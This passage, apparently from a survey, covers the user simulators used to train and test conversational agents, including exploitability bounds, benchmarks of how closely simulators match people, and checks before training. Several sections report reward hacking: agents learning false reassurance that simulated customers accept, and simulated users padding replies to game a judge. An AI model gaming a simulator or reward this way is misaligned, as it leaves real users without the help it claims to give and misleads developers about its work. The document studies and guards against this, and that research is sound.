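Since small reversals are nearly unavoidable, the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. It calls a model $\varepsilon$-exploitable if the two policies differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in both rankings. With $\delta$ defined as before, no such pair exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

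If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the most that a single turn can earn, this *safe horizon* is:

| Largest chance of a different reply | Safe horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 turns |
| 1% | 11 turns |
| 0.1% | 33 turns |

For long conversations, making the safe horizon ten times longer takes a user model about a hundred times more accurate.

The definition measures how strongly the two rankings disagree, not how much harm the disagreement does. The reassurance example is $\varepsilon$-exploitable only for $\varepsilon$ below 0.05, the gap in the simulator, although the real loss is 0.40. The safe horizon gives better protection than the definition suggests, because within it no policy's estimated total is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. The trained policy can then be at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, by Lobel and Parr's doubling argument.

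These results assume a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that can see the whole state. Conversations with a maximum length have a finite number of possible histories, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations of 1,000 tokens. The customer's goal and mood are also hidden from the agent, and the paper leaves hidden information to future work. In principle, treating the whole conversation so far as the state solves the problem of hidden information, since the user model then has to predict only how customers with that history reply on average.

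The safe horizon depends on $\delta$, the user model's largest error after any possible history. If the user model is completely wrong about one strange message, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to $1 + \varepsilon$ turns. So the theorems are a good reason to expect ranking errors, but a developer can't use them to determine how many turns are safe with a particular user model.

### An agent that did too well with one simulated customer

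*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like exploitation during training. LOGIGEN generates customer-service tasks, and a program scores each attempt by comparing the final database with the correct one. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter agent twice, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, and changed only the customer's *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are. At 0.1, the customer nearly always used the most probable wording, and at 1.0 its replies varied much more.

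The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-Bench with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. The first agent's score on the shop tasks peaked at around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or kept improving, and eventually overtook it. When DeepSeek played the customer in the test, the first agent's score did not fall, so a developer who tested only with the training simulator would have missed the decline.

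The higher training reward is weak evidence that something went wrong, because a predictable customer may simply be easier to serve. The fall with GPT-4.1 is much stronger evidence. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek. The same curves would also appear if the agent had lost some of its ability to deal with customers who write differently. Either way, an objective check of the database did not prevent the problem. GPT-4.1 was also a simulated customer, so the experiment doesn't show how either agent would have done with people.

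### Making the user model harder to exploit

Raising the user model's temperature is easy, but it mostly varies the wording. A simulated customer who accepts every reassurance will still do so, in different words. Varying what customers know, want and tolerate should help more. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) compares two versions of an agent, one fine-tuned on conversations with a standard simulated user and the other on a mixture that included many different personas. The mixture raised success with the standard user from 67.5% to 75%, and with four kinds of difficult user from 21.3% to only 25%. The largest gain, 12.5 points, was with confused users who keep second-guessing earlier decisions. The agents learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't test whether variety prevents exploitation during reinforcement learning.

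Phan and colleagues did use reinforcement learning. They trained their user model on 13 behaviours, including hiding its criteria, changing its requirements and refusing to clarify. Agents trained with it averaged 29.5 across the nine test users, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5. They did better with all nine, so a quirk of one test user is unlikely to explain the difference. The drawback is that such a user model needs several stages of training.

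An *ensemble* is a group of models trained on different samples of the same data. Janner and colleagues pick one at random for each simulated step, so a policy can't rely on a mistake that only one of them makes. Suppose three user models predict success rates of 95%, 60% and 40% for reassurance, and 90%, 85% and 80% for checking. Reassurance averages 65% and checking 85%, so training favours checking, which is correct. Other methods, which Dann and colleagues summarise, penalise the agent for actions that take it away from the known data.

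Ensembles fail when all the models make the same mistake, which is a serious risk for user models built from similar assistants. If all three accept empty reassurance, they will agree and be wrong. At the earlier prices of $240 to build a learned user model and $300 to run it, four extra models would add a moderate cost of about $2,160, as much as the pay for 860 human sessions. Most of the evidence for ensembles comes from simulated robots, where the models' errors are more likely to be independent.

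Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against exploitation directly. An opposing policy looks for behaviour whose real and simulated scores differ most, and the simulator then learns to reduce that difference:

$$\min_{\hat{M}} \max_{\pi} \big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M})\big|$$

$M$ is the real environment and $\hat{M}$ is the simulator. The search for the worst policy is provably a reinforcement-learning problem in itself, in which the reward at each step is the simulator's error. In control tasks, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the situations that mattered most. It also lets a simulator ignore details that don't affect the outcome, such as a customer's spelling. To apply the method to users, a developer would have to find out what people really do when an assistant gives them false reassurance, which means exposing them to the behaviour that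 training should avoid. Paid participants with invented bookings would therefore be a better choice than customers.

### Giving errors less room to grow

Janner and colleagues' main defence is to keep simulated experience short. Their method starts from a situation in real experience, continues for a few steps in the learned model, and repeats this from many starting points. For the booking assistant, a developer could take the first eight turns of a recorded conversation and let the agent and the user model continue for two more. With a 10% chance of a different reply at each turn, at most 19% of these continuations would diverge, compared with 65% over ten simulated turns.

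The theory behind this is less encouraging than the results. Janner and colleagues' first bound on the error was smallest at zero simulated steps, which would mean never using the model. They could justify a few steps only after measuring how well their models predicted outcomes under new policies. In their robot tasks, short continuations combined with an ensemble prevented exploitation, and the policies learned much faster than with earlier methods that used learned models. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length of the continuations to how far the model can be trusted in each situation. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this kind of training often uses about 5 to 20 simulated steps for every real one, once the model is reliable enough.

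Two simulated turns rarely show whether a booking will succeed, so the developer needs another model to estimate the final reward. Training can exploit that model's errors too. The recorded turns also come from an older assistant, so the agent gets little practice recovering from its own early mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the assistant trained only on recorded conversations beat the one trained with a prompted user on document editing, but lost to it on mathematics tutoring, where it scored 85% against 89.3%.

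Another way to limit exploitation is to keep the agent close to its original policy $\pi_0$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the policy's probabilities have changed and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If the agent only has to choose between checking and reassurance, the best policy under this rule multiplies the original odds of reassurance by $e^{0.05/\beta}$, because reassurance scores 0.05 higher in the simulator. Suppose the agent originally reassures in 10% of conversations:

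| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of reassurance | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 90.5% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 90.8% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 91.2% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 94.7% | 32% |
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 30% |

A strong penalty prevents most of the damage here, but it would limit a real five-point improvement just as much. The penalty takes little computation because it only compares the new policy's probabilities with the old one's. Zeng and colleagues set it to zero in their main training runs.

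### Signs of exploitation, and when to stop

The clearest sign of this exploitation is a training reward that keeps rising while the score with a different user model stalls or falls. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, a developer who tested regularly with GPT-4.1 could have kept the version from step 600 or 700. By the earlier formula, reliably detecting a fall from 55% to 50% takes about 1,560 conversations per version. At a little over one cent per conversation, each check would cost about $20, or more if an expensive commercial model played the user.

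Testing the agent with a second user model only works if that model doesn't share the first one's errors. If both rate reassuring replies too highly, both scores will rise as the agent gets worse. A developer who uses the same test model to choose among dozens of versions will also gradually favour versions that suit that model, so it helps to keep another model for the final test.

The agent's messages may change in visible ways too. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* reports that when a small language model judged a user model's replies during training, the replies became extremely long, repeated earlier turns word for word, confirmed details unnecessarily and asked superfluous questions. Some offered several alternative replies in brackets. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks, but others appeared. All of the tricks worked less well on a stronger judge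 that was not used in training, so scoring a sample of conversations with such a judge can serve as another check.

For the booking assistant, a developer could track conversation length, how often the agent says "all taken care of", and how often the simulated customer objects. A sudden fall in objections might mean that the agent has improved, but exploitation is more likely if the agent is also making fewer checks before it changes a booking.

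*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tries a more direct test, on agents that write plans for a simulator to interpret and score. The researchers collected 441 pairs of plans written for the same prompt, where one plan had earned points and the other had not. They then asked the agent's own model which plan would score higher. It couldn't reliably tell, which they take as evidence that the agent had not simply learned what the simulator scores highly. The test is easy to run, but this result is only mildly reassuring, because a model may have learned to write plans that the simulator scores highly without being able to recognise them.

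Real people can check a suspicious message without taking part in a whole conversation. A developer could show 100 people the conversation up to that message and ask each what they would write next. At a minute each and $15 an hour, this would cost $25. If the simulated customer thanks the assistant but most of the people ask which flight they are on, the developer has found the error and has 100 real replies to start correcting it with.

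## Measuring how closely a user model matches real people

Before training starts, a developer needs to evaluate the user model as a whole, rather than one suspicious reply. The easiest test to run measures how much probability the model gives to messages that real users wrote. More demanding tests compare, in increasing order of difficulty, its writing style with people's, its behaviour across many conversations with theirs, and its goals with those of a particular user. The most demanding test checks whether simulated and real users agree on which agents are better. A user model that does well on an easier test can still do badly on a harder one.

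### Likelihood and writing style

A likelihood test needs real conversations that the user model has not seen, but no participants or judge. In one experiment by Suh and colleagues, it was a fairly good guide to how well assistants trained with each user model would perform. They fine-tuned user models of three sizes on WildChat, and the larger ones predicted unseen messages better. They then trained one assistant with each user model and tested the assistants on WildBench, where every request has a checklist of about 11 requirements. The assistant trained with the largest user model met 64.8% of the requirements, compared with 61.5% and 60.7% for the other two and 51.1% before training.

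Those three user models belonged to one family and were trained on the same data. Likelihood is less useful for comparing models of different kinds, and many commercial models don't provide probabilities for text they didn't generate. The test also returns to the real conversation at every turn, so it can't measure how a user model's own odd messages would affect the rest of the conversation.

Style tests measure whether simulated messages look like a person's. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) scored simulated users on how closely each resembled a particular person, using both a program that recognises authors by their writing and a language model as judge. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the users, one method of writing personas ranked first on the authorship measure and last with the judge. That method used none of the person's own writing, which is a good reason to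 distrust the authorship measure. Style tests also don't measure whether a simulated user makes the same decisions as the person. It could imitate their typing perfectly and still accept a flight they would have refused.

### 451 people in the simulated customer's place

To compare behaviour across a population, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in the 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. People and models also filled in a survey about how well the agent had done.

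The resulting *User-Sim Index* is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, clarification, and reaction to errors. Each of these averages several features that a program can count. If a feature has the value $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, its score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For example, 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's contained a polite word such as "please", which gives a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 7.

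The fifth score compares the agent's success with simulated and real customers. It sorts the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculates the *expected calibration error*:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} w_b\, \big|p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

Here $w_b$ is the share of tasks at level $b$, and the two $p$ values are the success rates at that level. If a simulator is ten points too generous on easy tasks and ten points too harsh on hard ones, the errors add up instead of cancelling out. The sixth score uses the average difference between the model's and people's survey ratings of the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1:

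$$\text{Index} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big[D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \mathrm{ECE}) + 100(1 - \text{rating error})\big]$$

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Errors | Success | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
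| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 59.2 |

The score of 92.7 comes from comparing the three groups of people with one another, so it is a realistic upper limit for a simulator. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, at 76.0. General ability was a poor predictor of a model's score, since the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5, ten points more than Claude Opus 4.

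The separate scores are more useful than the index. An average error of ten percentage points in the agent's success rate lowers the index by only 1.7 points, although an error that large could easily mislead training.

The agent served most of the general-purpose models more successfully than it served people, succeeding in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. One reason is that simulated customers give information early. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns, compared with eight for the person.

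Simulated customers also cooperate when the agent goes wrong. In an airline task, the agent couldn't find the right trip from New York to Chicago. The human customer refused the proposed changes and repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different route. Phrases suggesting another approach appeared in 19.1% of GPT-4o's messages and 8.4% of people's. These percentages cover all messages, not just those that followed a mistake, so they only roughly measure how customers react to errors.

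User models can err in opposite directions. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of messages, twice the rate of real people (7.3%). UserLM-8B did so in only 3.0%, and it sounded certain ten times as often as people did.

The models rated the experience of interacting with the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded. τ-bench's automatic reward also agreed poorly with people's judgments. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0. Some participants may have missed the agent's mistakes, as callers in the Cambridge telephone experiments often did, and some of τ-bench's tasks are faulty.

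Telling a model about these differences doesn't necessarily correct them. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

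The participants were playing roles, and real customers may be even less like the simulators. A GPT-5 judge also removed conversations in which participants seemed not to follow their instructions. One of the researchers checked 51 of its decisions and found that it had rejected 6 of 40 acceptable conversations. If it tends to reject odd but genuine behaviour, the remaining conversations make people look more orderly than they are.

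### Which conversations fail, and for whom

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, introduced the comparison by difficulty. They had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. They chose the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, taking three tasks at each level from 0 to 5 successes, so the simulated success rate was 50% overall. With white Americans who speak Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time overall, but the simulated and real rates differed by an average of 11.7 points across the six levels.

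For all American participants together, the error was 15.1 points. With these participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, but in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer. Chance probably explains part of this difference. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time will still fail five times in a row in 17% of cases, so if tasks are chosen because the agent failed them, it will tend to do better on the next attempt, whether the customer is real or simulated.

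The results varied by group. These are for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Agent's success | Average error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences between countries in the agent's success rate could be due to chance. The difference between the two American dialects is statistically significant with all ages combined. It was widest among people over 55, where the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of one dialect and 33.4% with speakers of the other, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A developer who tested with one simulated customer would see only a single success rate, which wouldn't show that the agent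 serves some people worse than others.

The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% of the time with Sonnet 4.5.

Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users to see who had caused each failure. The user alone was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with real people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. The agent alone was responsible for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. An agent that trains on simulated failures therefore gets plenty of practice at avoiding its own mistakes but too little at recovering from the user's.

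Kantharuban and Mueller test whether a simulator can reproduce the outcome of one person's conversation. Their method, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers describing the user's behaviour, then converts that list into written instructions for any language model. They used it to replay 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the user, the match between simulated and real outcomes scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for the same model without a persona and about 0.49 for random guessing. When the agent caused the failure in both the real and simulated conversations, the match between the types of mistake scored 0.22, compared with 0.14 without a persona.

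These gains are modest, especially since CUE had read the whole conversation it was trying to reproduce. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the user, CUE scored 0.57, compared with 0.56 for the model without a persona. Two older persona methods made Gemini's messages more natural but its outcomes less accurate. The more natural-sounding method produced a success rate 34 points away from the human rate, compared with 21 points for no persona.

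### Ten deliberate faults

In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues at UCLA and Arena tested the methods used to measure how closely user models match real people (*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*). They started with real sessions in which people worked with agents on websites, games and documents. A language model played each user with a new agent, then did so again with a deliberate fault.

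| Fault | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one particular agent's errors |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | Stays critical of any agent because the original user disliked the first one |
| Approving broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing parts |
| Stopping early | Leaves after about half as many messages as the real user wrote |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages |
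| Changed goal | Pursues a plausible but different result |
| No constraints | Forgets requirements that were not in the opening request |
| Changed persona | Writes in a contrasting style |
| Co-debugging | Diagnoses the agent's problems and suggests fixes |
| Changed language | Switches language after the opening request |

They applied three existing sets of measures, SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together, to both versions. A set counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its measures was reliably lower for the faulty version. Even by this generous rule, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. None detected favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

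Some combined scores tended to be higher for a faulty simulated user than for a sound one. When the fault was approving broken work, the sound version had the higher combined score in only 34% of pairs for SimulatorArena and 37% for VISTA, counting ties as half. A developer who chose a user model by either score would therefore favour one that approves broken work, which teaches an agent to reassure people instead of helping them.

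The User-Sim Index didn't help much in separating sound groups from those with a favouring user. With a threshold that let through only 5% of groups with a favouring user, the index's behavioural scores kept 10% of sound groups, while comparing how the simulated users ranked the agents with a reference ranking kept 98%. The test is a little unfair to the index because it left out the scores for success and ratings, where favouritism would be most likely to appear.

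Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose replacing the existing measures with scores at three levels. The first compares a ranking of agents based on simulated users' reactions with a ranking from real users. The second compares groups of simulated and real users on what they do in each message, how long they talk, how they react to errors, and how much of the information they provide. The third checks each conversation for the original user's goal, constraints and persona. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so a very low score at one level lowers it sharply.

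This set of measures detected all ten faults, but the same researchers chose the faults and designed the measures, and a larger set has more chances to detect something. The set also has weaknesses. The simulated users wrote more messages than real ones, so cutting their conversations short made them score as more realistic at the second level. And when only half of a group approved broken work, none of the second-level scores distinguished that group from a sound one.

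The third level depends on what the original agent did. In one session, a beginner wanted to start a YouTube channel and picked "Alternate History and Future Worlds" from an agent's ideas. In the replay, the simulated user picked a channel about digital mysteries. This received full marks for keeping the goal under VISTA and SWE-Together, but counted as a major change under the new measure. However, the new agent had offered its own ideas, and the real user might have liked one of those too. The mismatch is clearer in another case, where the real user repeatedly asked for a payment card in 8K resolution, but the simulated user noticed that the image was much smaller, said it would not insist, and approved it.

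The researchers then scored six simulators on 351 real sessions in 23 languages:

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Group behaviour | Individual faithfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
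| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator was best at every level. SimulatorArena's simulated user ranked agents best, with a *Kendall's τ* (the share of agent pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of 0.67. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so it put 30 in the right order and 6 in the wrong order. The Sonnet 5 simulator behaved more like real users but got only 26 pairs right.

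### Users who keep moving while the agent thinks

In all these tests, the customer waits for the agent's reply, but someone cooking at a stove doesn't wait. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) simulates kitchens, apartments and phone screens in which a language model plays a person doing a task while an assistant watches and gives advice. The simulated person can forget a step, ask a question or change plans, and keeps acting while the assistant prepares its answer.

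Including this delay changed which assistant performed best. When every answer in the kitchen took the same short time, Gemini 4 Argon led, finishing 60.9% of tasks on time. With its real response time, it finished only 33.1%, and the faster Muse Glimmer led with 42.7%. Testing with a user model that waits for the agent to respond would therefore have ranked the two assistants in the wrong order for this use.

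In a study with 45 people, the automatic score for assistance quality agreed with participants' preferences in 78.5% of comparisons between two assistants. The simulated users resembled people in the length of their messages (a similarity of 0.89 out of 1) and in how readily they asked for guidance (0.98), but they spoke far more often than people did (0.05). Zheng and colleagues suspect that the program gives the simulated user too many chances to speak.

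They also trained a small assistant in the kitchen for 12 GRPO updates. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 42.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the user, and from 64.4% to 67.8% in a separate run with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before training, the assistant's success rate was 31 points higher with Gemini 3.8 Flash than with 3.7, a far larger difference than training made in either run. No real people tested the trained assistants.

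### Why a low-scoring user model can still be useful

On the User-Sim Index, 21 of the 27 prompted models scored higher than UserLM-8B, which Naous, Laban and colleagues had trained on real users' messages. That can be true alongside the finding by Suh and colleagues that a user model fine-tuned in much the same way was more useful than prompted ones, because it produced an assistant that real people preferred.

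UserLM-8B started from a base model with eight billion parameters, while Suh and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions. Following instructions matters on τ-bench, where the user model plays a customer and has to keep to a detailed script. UserLM-8B sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates with all four specialised models to poor instruction-following, not to greater realism.

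The tasks differ even more. WildChat's users mostly ask for help with writing, and Suh and colleagues trained a general assistant on the same kind of conversation. Compared with the simplest prompted user, their fine-tuned user raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Booking is closer to mathematics and coding because it has a correct answer. A demand invented by the simulated user can therefore spoil a booking, even though it may be good practice for a writing assistant.

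Finally, the index measures how closely a user model resembles people, while the training study measures what an assistant learned. A user model can differ from people on average and still produce situations that an assistant needs to practise. Kantharuban and Mueller's results fit this explanation. Simulated conversations from UserLM covered a wide range of human behaviour, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.01 for a prompted Llama model of the same size. But the agent's success rate with UserLM differed from its success rate with people by 39 points, compared with 21 points for the prompted model.

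Suh and colleagues' results show that this variety can affect how well an assistant performs. The assistant trained with the simplest prompted user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user and 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7 with the simplest prompted user and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one. Its advantage over an assistant trained with a better prompted user also grew as conversations with the fine-tuned user got longer.

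Similarly, MIMESIS came last of the six simulators above, but agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 in Phan and colleagues' tests. In the six-simulator comparison, MIMESIS was given only a goal and the agent's text, and most of the tasks involved files.

The difference in tasks probably explains most of the conflict, but no study has isolated its effect. Researchers could test this by training one booking agent with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the customer and another with a model fine-tuned on real service conversations, then comparing how both agents perform with real customers. Until they do, a high User-Sim Index is better evidence that a user model suits τ-bench than that it will train a good agent.

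### A checklist before training

1. Set aside human conversations that the user model has never seen, with each person's conversations kept together. Divide them into two groups and compare the groups with each other, because a user model cannot be expected to match people better than people match one another.
2. Measure likelihood on these conversations if the model reports probabilities, and use it only to choose between similar models.
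3. Compare message length, facts given per message, questions, objections and conversation length, and look at each result before averaging any of them.
4. Read several dozen simulated conversations beside their instructions. Look for changed goals, relaxed limits, invented demands and facts the user revealed without being asked.
5. Pair the user model with a deliberately bad agent, such as one that reassures customers without changing the booking. If the simulated customer says thank you, training will probably find the same weakness.
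6. Compare an agent's success with simulated and real users at each level of difficulty and for each main group of customers, and check who caused the failures. With three people on each of 100 tasks, the human side costs about $750 at $2.50 a session.
7. Have the user model rank several agents that real users have already ranked, including one that is pleasant but careless. Use real response times if customers will not wait.
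8. Instruct a copy of the user model to accept broken work and repeat the measurements. If the scores do not get worse, the original's good scores mean little.
9. Repeat the fourth and sixth checks with a partly trained agent, because the user model may be accurate only for the kind of agent in the old records.

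## Modelling users who learn, adapt or can be influenced

A user model can pass all of these checks and still fail to capture how the agent changes its users. Users may *learn*, as when a student comes to understand fractions because of a tutor's explanation. They may *adapt*, as when a regular customer stops explaining every request in full because the assistant no longer needs the detail. Or the agent may *influence* them, as when a shopper comes to want a more expensive television because the agent praised it. Identifying each kind of change requires different data, which ordinary logs seldom contain.

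### Students who learn

Suppose a tutor's records show that 40% of students passed the next exercise after a worked example and 70% passed after a short hint. The tutor probably gave worked examples to the students who were struggling, but a user model fitted to these records would predict that worked examples teach less. To measure how much each type of explanation teaches, a developer has to assign the types at random, test students before and after, and test them again weeks later to see whether the learning lasted.

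Prompted students are no substitute for this data, because they usually know the material already. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether such students respond to what a teacher tells them. For example, a pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column gets 63 for 82 − 25. The teacher's feedback either explained borrowing, addressed a different mistake, or said only that the answer was wrong. If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of pupils who then give the right answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the score is

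$$\mathrm{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

A pupil who changes only after relevant feedback scores 1, and one who changes equally often after any feedback scores 0.

| Model playing the pupil | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The prompt gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which might explain their behaviour. However, when asked to explain the wrong answer first, several stronger models described the misconception well and still dropped it after any feedback. A tutor trained with such a simulated pupil has no incentive to find out why the pupil made the mistake.

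Fine-tuning raised a small model's score by up to 0.56. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples, and the researchers chose the rule that simulated pupils should change only after relevant feedback. A real pupil who made a careless slip may well correct it after hearing only "try again".

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used records of 30 chess players, 15 people learning English and 15 mathematics students. They trained one simulator for each of the three subjects on many learners, then adapted a copy to each person. The chess simulators correctly predicted a player's next move 51% of the time, against 23% for a prompted GPT-5.4. When given a tutor's guidance on a bad move, they switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, against 72% for GPT-5.4.

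The second result is weaker evidence about real students than the first. A language model wrote the chess guidance afterwards, so the players never saw it, and the simulator is scored against the right answer instead of what the player did next. A simulated student that obeyed every hint would score 100%, but it might be much easier to teach than a person.

Yang and colleagues also trained a chess tutor that was rewarded for improving the simulated student's move. Competitive players found no misleading errors in 90.5% of its explanations, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and rated its teaching 3.31 out of 5, compared with 3.08. The first tutor's reward also included separate scores for describing the board correctly and for teaching style, which could explain much of its gain in accuracy. Nobody measured whether chess players improved, and the simulators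 model only a single response to guidance, not what a student remembers or forgets between lessons.

### Users who adapt

People also change how they write as their assistants improve. In an experiment reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), people randomly assigned to a stronger image generator wrote longer, more refined prompts over time. The researchers replayed the prompts to separate the effect of the new wording from that of the better generator, and found that the wording accounted for nearly half of the improvement. A user model that kept writing the old prompts would miss that part of the improvement.

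Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of prompts that spelled out the action the user wanted fell by 14.9 percentage points, and users relied more on ChatGPT to infer it. A better model led users to give more detail with image generators but less with ChatGPT, so a developer can't assume which way users will adapt. The two samples probably also contain different people and tasks. This is a common problem with logs, because who uses a product, and for what, changes along with the assistant. An A/B test of the old and new assistants separates the effect of the assistant from these other changes, but it has to run long enough for habits to change, and some customers get the worse version in the meantime.

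A regular customer of the booking assistant might adapt by writing only "same as last month". An agent trained with a user model that always types out the full flight details would get no practice with such requests.

### Beliefs that shift during a conversation

A sales record may show that a customer bought an extended warranty, but not whether they wanted one before the agent mentioned it. To identify influence, researchers have to ask people beforehand what they believe or want, randomly assign some of them to an unrelated conversation, and ask everyone again afterwards. Decisions are better evidence than stated opinions, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also measured decisions with real stakes in its experiments in the US, the UK and India.

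In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people, who rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after each message. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest shifted sharply towards GPT-5's side early on, then partly reversed, and ended an average of 44 points closer to it than they began.

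Prompted language models didn't behave like this. On average, a program that just repeated "This proposition is true" (or false) moved them more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, repetition moved a simulated person by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved the same simulated person by less than one. The test didn't include people for comparison, but they would surely not be so easy to convince.

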